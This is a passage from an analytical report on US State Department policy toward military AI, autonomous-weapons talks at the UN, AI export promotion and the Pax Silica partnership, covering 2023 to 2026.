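1. Military lawyers review the software before anyone uses it. They ask whether commanders will get enough information to tell a depot from a school, and to weigh the likely harm to civilians against the military gain.
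2. A senior official decides whether to field it, since a mistake could kill many people.
3. The army defines the use, say for open country and not for cities, and tests the software on video from the region where it will fight. If the developers trained it mostly on one country's buildings, it may mistake ordinary farm sheds elsewhere for depots. This is the kind of unintended bias that the army should look for.
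4. Analysts learn where the software tends to fail. The army also keeps the means to shut it down if it starts proposing targets that make no sense.

If the software proposes 100 buildings a day and an analyst needs half an hour to check each one properly, the army needs seven analysts, because each can check only 16 in an eight-hour shift. A single analyst would have less than five minutes per building and would probably approve most of them on trust. Training is supposed to prevent this, but the declaration sets no minimum time for a check and no acceptable rate of error. An army could complete all four steps and still have a person approve buildings without properly checking them.

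### Whether a voluntary text was worth having

The first argument for the declaration is that it was quick to negotiate. Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, but any one of them can block a decision there. The Department took the declaration from a first draft to 47 endorsers in nine months because it could leave out the countries that disagreed.

The declaration also covers more than the Geneva talks, which deal with weapons that can find and attack targets by themselves. It applies to all military AI, including software that sorts intelligence, plans supply routes or, as in the example, proposes a target for a person to approve. A treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover software that only proposes targets.

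The declaration's supporters also hoped that armies would learn from each other. The U.S. State Department wanted endorsers to share good practice, hold exchanges between experts and help countries with less capacity. A small army could adopt another country's testing procedure without waiting for a treaty. The 2024 working groups began an effort to arrange this kind of cooperation.

Campaigners for a treaty objected on the day of the launch. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of advocacy groups, said the declaration fell "drastically short" of what most states in the UN talks wanted, because it allowed autonomous weapons without saying which ones were unacceptable. Gizmodo Australia reported that Ousman Noor, a campaigner, called the declaration worse than the position American diplomats had already taken at the UN.

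Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and any whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*), but the declaration contains neither ban.

Under both administrations, the United States has replied that the laws of war already apply whatever the weapon. An army may not deliberately bomb a school, with or without AI. The Red Cross answers that these laws do not deal well enough with the particular risks of autonomous weapons, as The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. The Red Cross has the stronger argument. The law protects the school in the example, but neither the law nor the declaration sets a minimum time that an analyst must spend looking at it.

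The critics are also right that nobody checks compliance. There are no inspectors or penalties, and endorsers need not publish their test results or legal reviews. One reply is that compliance with a treaty would also be hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot easily see whether a drone waits for a person's approval, and a software update could change that overnight. This is a real difficulty for anyone drafting a treaty, but it does not show that the declaration has changed how any army behaves, and evidence of that is hard to find.

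Some governments that endorsed the declaration still sought a binding treaty, although some critics had feared that the voluntary text would take the place of one. Two endorsers, Ireland and Austria, which had agreed to chair one of the working groups, were among seven countries that proposed treaty negotiations in 2026.

### The American position since January 2025

The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn the declaration, but it does not seem to have recruited new endorsers or called another full meeting. American diplomats have largely stopped promoting it. The declaration is a political commitment with no expiry date, and other governments can go on using it.

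Thomas DiNanno, who also oversees the Bureau of Emerging Threats, took over Jenkins's former post in October 2025. He does not seem to have stated a public position on military AI, so the best guide to the Department's view is American delegations' votes and statements at the UN within weeks of his arrival.

| UN resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | U.S. vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, 2024 (committee vote) | 165 | 2 | 6 | For |
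| Military AI, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Against |
| AI in the control of nuclear weapons, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against |

The 2024 figures come from the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, and the rest come from its *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

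The first two rows show the clearest change. In 2024 only Russia and North Korea opposed the resolution on military AI. A year later the United States joined them, along with Israel and Burundi. The new resolution required little, and its main practical step was a three-day meeting in 2026 for states to exchange views, according to Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In explaining its vote, the United States said it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI." It worried that such talks might lead to a global system of control over the technology and over American troops.

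The U.S. vote against the nuclear resolution is weak evidence that Washington has abandoned human control. The resolution demanded human control over the systems that command nuclear weapons, which is close to what the Department had asked of all states in February 2023. But Britain and France also voted against it, and both had joined the United States in 2022 in promising to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. The resolution also tied its demand to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, a goal on which these governments often vote against the majority.

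The administration also turned down a voluntary agreement outside the UN, although an objection to UN control would not rule out agreements of that kind, such as the declaration itself. The third summit on military AI met in A Coruña, Spain, on February 4 and 5, 2026, to discuss how to put principles into practice, according to HCSS's *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit* (2026). Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a non-binding set of principles and that the United States and China did not. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, the United States was one of about 60 countries that endorsed a similar "Blueprint for Action."

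### The Geneva decision of November 2026

American diplomats were more active in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. These take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts or bans arms considered especially cruel or indiscriminate. In September 2026 the members tried to agree on a draft that could be the basis for negotiations. The United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions, according to *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026).

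A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. Washington wanted something closer to guidelines than a treaty, and it formally asked at least six countries for support. Another diplomat saw the requests as a sign that the Americans were trying to reach consensus. India and Russia also favored guidelines, as did Turkey, an endorser of the Political Declaration.

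When the members met again on November 16, they had several proposals in front of them:

| Who proposed it | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control |
| The chair of the conference | Two years to negotiate a legally binding agreement |
| Britain, France and Germany | Negotiations that left open whether the result would be binding |
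| The United States | Five years of talks toward a non-binding agreement |

The conference ended early on November 21 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as Newsday's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. The agreement did not settle whether the accord would be binding. It was close to the European proposal and followed the chair's timetable.

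Washington therefore got part of what it wanted. It avoided committing to a treaty, but its diplomats accepted two years instead of five and did not persuade the others to rule out a treaty. They could have blocked the decision, since the convention works by consensus, but they did not. This suggests that the administration is willing to accept talks in a forum where it keeps a veto, despite what it told the General Assembly about UN control.

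About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Stop Killer Robots puts the number at 130, probably because it counts countries outside the convention. The coalition called the outcome "watered-down." A diplomat who took part was more hopeful, telling Reuters that a binding agreement "remains a possibility" and that the short deadline helped.

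## Rubio, Helberg and the promotion of American AI abroad

The Trump administration resisted common rules for AI at the UN, but it has worked hard to sell the technology abroad. Trump set this task in July 2025 in the AI Action Plan, a broad policy paper, and in an executive order, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). He wanted other countries to adopt American AI and standards so that they would depend less on technology from America's adversaries. Marco Rubio and Jacob Helberg have led the State Department's part of this work. The order gave Rubio new duties, and Helberg started an international partnership called Pax Silica.

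### The export program

Under the order, groups of companies offer foreign buyers a "full-stack" package, meaning everything a customer needs to run AI. The table shows its five layers, using the invented example of a health ministry that wants software to look for tuberculosis in chest X-rays.

| Layer | What it includes | What the ministry would get |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips, servers, storage, cloud services, networking | Computing power in a data center |
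| Data | Systems that move and label data | Software that collects X-rays from clinics and labels them |
| Models | AI models and systems | A model that can read the images |
| Security | Protection for the models and systems | Controls against theft and tampering |
| Applications | Software for a particular use | A program that shows doctors which X-rays look suspicious |

Each group of companies also had to name its target countries, explain who would build, own and operate the data centers, list the federal help it wanted, and comply with American export controls.

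The Commerce Department runs the program, and its secretary chooses the packages after consulting Rubio, the secretaries of defense and energy, and the White House science office. Rubio has a larger role after that choice, as chair of the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, a committee of federal agencies that dates from June 2024, under Biden. The Action Plan, which IAPS's *Promoting the Stack* quotes, also assigned work to the Export-Import Bank, the International Development Finance Corporation and the Trade and Development Agency. Federal agencies can offer loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, political risk insurance and feasibility studies.

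Rubio must write a single government strategy for AI exports and coordinate funding and diplomatic support for the chosen packages. He must also encourage "pro-innovation" regulation in partner countries and look for foreign rules that hold back American sellers. His power is mainly to coordinate. If a foreign health ministry liked a package but could not pay for it at once, his committee could bring in the agencies that lend money or insure the investment. The lending agencies would still make their own decisions, and Commerce would still decide whether the chips could leave the country.

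Companies had submitted 78 applications to Commerce by July 2026, three times its internal estimate, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials warned at the time, a year after the State Department's layoffs, that both departments had too few people for this kind of work.

Commerce named the first 33 packages on November 16, 2026, nearly 16 months after Trump signed the order. American commercial diplomats will offer them to foreign buyers from a "menu," according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). (Commerce now uses "SI," for "super intelligence," instead of "AI.") The chosen groups get faster export control reviews and priority when Commerce refers projects for federal financing. Nineteen companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead the 33 groups. Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms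 in US AI export push* (2026) noted that being chosen gives companies access to government support but not an export contract. Federal lenders do not appear to have announced financing for any of the 33 by early December.

*It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warned in June that the government might end up approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. The first selections support this concern. Salesforce, which leads one of the 33 groups, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. A second phase opened on November 30 for companies with a particular foreign sale in mind, which need to supply only the layers the buyer wants. This will suit more buyers but make it harder to tell whether the government caused a sale. A good test would be to count deals that had stalled over financing or licensing and went ahead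 after Rubio's committee or Commerce stepped in.

Commerce also makes its own agreements with foreign governments. In November it agreed to allow exports to Qatar of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Qatar had joined Helberg's partnership in January, but Commerce, which controls chip exports, announced the deal.

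### Helberg's case for Pax Silica

Helberg became under secretary in October 2025. He had worked at Google, advised the head of the data company Palantir, and written a book about technological competition with China. In a January 2026 talk at a Washington think tank, published in the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), he said that the United States had to win three races, for innovation, market share and secure supply chains, and that the third supports the other two. American companies cannot build better models or sell more of them if they run short of chips, and chipmakers cannot make chips without minerals that often come from China.

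He also argued that no company can fix this alone. A chip designer sends its design to a manufacturer and often does not know where the manufacturer's minerals come from. New mines and refineries also face dumping, in which a competitor sells below cost to drive them out of business. Suppose an Australian refinery must charge $100 per kilogram of a metal to cover its costs, and a subsidized rival sells at $70 until the refinery closes. The rival can then charge $130 because chipmakers have no other supplier. Helberg wanted partner countries to act together against dumping and to give each other's minerals preferential access to their markets. He also wanted them to agree on which technologies and infrastructure to protect, so that a trusted supplier would not sell its main port to a foreign military.

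Private companies would run the projects, and governments would remove obstacles and provide incentives. Helberg denied that any of this was aimed at one country, saying, "It's actually not a China strategy, it's an America strategy."

### What the partners signed

The founding document is the Pax Silica Declaration of December 12, 2025. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) lists seven signatories. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* gives 11, probably because it includes countries that signed later.

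| When | Who joined |
|---|---|
| December 12, 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates |
| Between then and the June summit | Finland, India, Norway, Philippines, Sweden |
| Around the June 2026 summit | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama |

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, counted 25 signatories by August in *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), and the table accounts for 23 of them. Counts of new members from the summit varied. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported nine, for a total of 22, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported ten. Taiwan, which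 makes most of the world's advanced chips, supports the principles through a separate statement but is not a formal signatory.

The Netherlands was the most useful addition because it is home to ASML, whose machines print the patterns on advanced chips. The Dutch government had earlier declined to sign despite repeated American requests. Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics see the partnership as unfocused and ask why it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

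Signing the declaration commits a government to very little. The signatories say they want to reduce "excessive dependencies," cooperate against dumping, and give trusted partners access to advanced technology, but they set no targets, deadlines or penalties. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* reads the text mainly as a signal to the rest of the world, since it contains no new policy on semiconductors. That description is fair, but such a text can still help if it gets officials to plan particular projects together.

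A larger group of 35 countries and regions signed a second text at the June summit, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026). In the text, published as the ministry's *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, the signatories support "pro-innovation" regulation, more private investment, and joint exports of AI to other countries. They mention the rule of law but not human rights, which were central to the 2024 American resolution at the UN. Helberg said that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction, according to Prokerala's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026).

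On November 15, 2026, at a retreat Helberg had convened, ten governments endorsed the San Francisco Declaration. They were the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* that the signatories intend to protect sensitive technology, including the knowledge of how to make it, and critical infrastructure such as ports, power systems and communications networks. Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden expected to sign within days.

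The ten governments also planned five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security. Helberg had promised working groups in January to avoid "dialogue for the sake of dialogue," but ten months later the partners were still setting them up. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the signatories an "exclusive small circle."

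### Money announced and money spent

The Department has announced at least $300 million for Pax Silica, but there is no public evidence that it has spent any of it. Normally, Congress appropriates federal money, then the Department commits it to a recipient, and then the Department pays the recipient. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), from Bureaucracy Times, a small news site that searched federal records, found that neither of the two main projects had clearly moved past appropriation.

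The larger project is a $250 million fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. On March 26, 2026, the Department announced that it intended to work with Congress to provide foreign assistance for the fund. It also hoped for money from private investors and other governments' investment funds. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much Congress had appropriated or how much the Department had paid out.

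The other project, PaxPass, is a system for checking cargo, starting in Panama. Helberg announced $50 million for it at the June summit. The system would compare a shipment's cargo list with its customs declaration and shipping records, use AI to estimate the risk, and let trusted cargo through faster. The Department opened applications on August 12 and closed them on August 20. Eight days is very little time to prepare a proposal of this size, so the schedule favored companies that already knew about the project. The public notice listed the program's total funding as $0, which may be a clerical error, since the Department had described a commitment of up to $50 million. Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had received an award by November 17.

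### The "kill switch" dispute

Countries that build public services on American AI have to trust that they will keep their access. On June 12, 2026, a block on foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models gave them reason to doubt that. The block was temporary, but foreign customers had seen that they could lose access to an American model. It also strengthened the European case for "digital sovereignty," which the Department had opposed since Blinken was secretary.

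European governments joined Pax Silica despite the block. Less than two weeks after June 12, Helberg announced that the European Commission, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands had signed on. Their joining is weak evidence that they felt reassured, because signing demanded little of them and did not require them to buy American AI.

Helberg defended American technology that same week in the Financial Times. He cited Israel and the United Arab Emirates, which had used it to build strong technology sectors of their own, as proof that Washington was not promoting only its own interests. According to Start Magazine's *All about Pax Silica*, he also prefers "innovation sovereignty" to digital sovereignty and thinks the UN's approach risks "synchronized mediocrity." His examples show that a country can gain a lot from American AI while it has access, but not what happens if it loses that access,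 the question the June block had raised.

On July 16, Rubio addressed that question in a cable to American embassies, denying that the United States had a "kill switch" for its AI. But a country can lose access without one. If the health ministry in the earlier example sends each X-ray to a model on an American company's servers, the company can cut off the service, and American law may require it to. If the ministry runs its own copy of the model in its own data center, the software will keep working, although the ministry may lose updates and will need American permission to import new chips. The details of each sale therefore matter more than Rubio's assurance, especially who owns the data center and whether the customer holds a copy of the model. The export program already requires companies to explain who will own and operate the data centers, so Rubio's committee could favor packages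 that leave more control with the buyer.

### The draft letter on choosing sides

While Rubio was reassuring foreign governments that they could rely on American AI, the Department was preparing to tell them not to join China's rival framework. On August 14, Reuters reported on a draft letter it had obtained, addressed to the 35 signatories of the June statement. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the draft as warning that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The draft, which did not name China, described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment and not just a "membership subscription," and urged governments to choose deliberately.

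Kazakhstan had prompted the concern. It joined Pax Silica in June, and Helberg celebrated it as the first member from Central Asia. It then joined the Chinese framework, becoming the only country known to belong to both. Kazakhstan has large reserves of minerals that advanced chips require, and the United States had just announced plans for a joint economic zone there to protect mineral supplies. Washington therefore has as much reason to avoid pushing Kazakhstan out of Pax Silica as it has to worry about the country's ties to China.

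The draft is hard to reconcile with Helberg's statement in January that Pax Silica was not a China strategy. Its requests also went beyond what the recipients had agreed to. At least ten of the 35 recipients had signed only the June statement, which the Department had described as a symbolic agreement on a "common purpose." The Department can still withhold investment opportunities and help with buying American AI, but neither text gives it a way to punish a country that joins both sides.

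It is not publicly known whether the Department sent the letter. Reuters could not establish when it would go out or whether the wording would change, and the Department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents."

### Protests in the Philippines

The strongest public opposition to Pax Silica has come from the Philippines, whose government agreed to develop an industrial and data center hub in New Clark City, about two hours from Manila. Maxwell reports that the site would cover about 3,000 football fields. Protesters gathered outside the American embassy in August, and by November tens of thousands of people were demonstrating. More than 70 organizations have formed a network to oppose the project.

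Farmers, students and activists say the hub could strain water and electricity supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. Government estimates put its water use at up to 90 million liters a day, enough for 600,000 people at 150 liters each. That amount is large enough to justify the critics' concern, though the effect on residents will depend on where the water comes from.

Helberg's idea of innovation sovereignty offers the Philippines a larger part in the AI economy and more industry of its own, which is a serious argument for a country that wants investment. But the argument is about national gains and does not address the protesters' question of who will lose land and water. The Philippine government would have to answer that question with guarantees on resettlement and water use, and the Department could make these a condition of its support.

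### Trump at the UN and the "super intelligence" cable

At the UN in September 2026, Trump rejected international regulation of AI, but not all cooperation on the technology. That month his Treasury Secretary proposed that the United States and China tell each other about serious AI incidents. Helberg has spent much of the year asking governments to coordinate their policies, and said in January that he wanted partners to deregulate together. The administration mainly objects to international bodies that could restrict American companies, and it is willing to use international agreements to keep regulation light.

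In the October cable that DiMolfetta and Heckman reported, the Department told its staff to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI." Commerce has made the same change. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) presents the center as the main gateway for American AI exports, although its picture of the building is still labeled "National AI Center." Foreign media have also started to use the term. The Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) refers to "super intelligence supply chains."

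The new term is likely to confuse other governments. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds people at almost every mental task, but the Department now uses it for any AI, including office chatbots. A diplomat promoting the June statement has to say "super intelligence" in conversation, although the text that 35 governments signed uses "AI."
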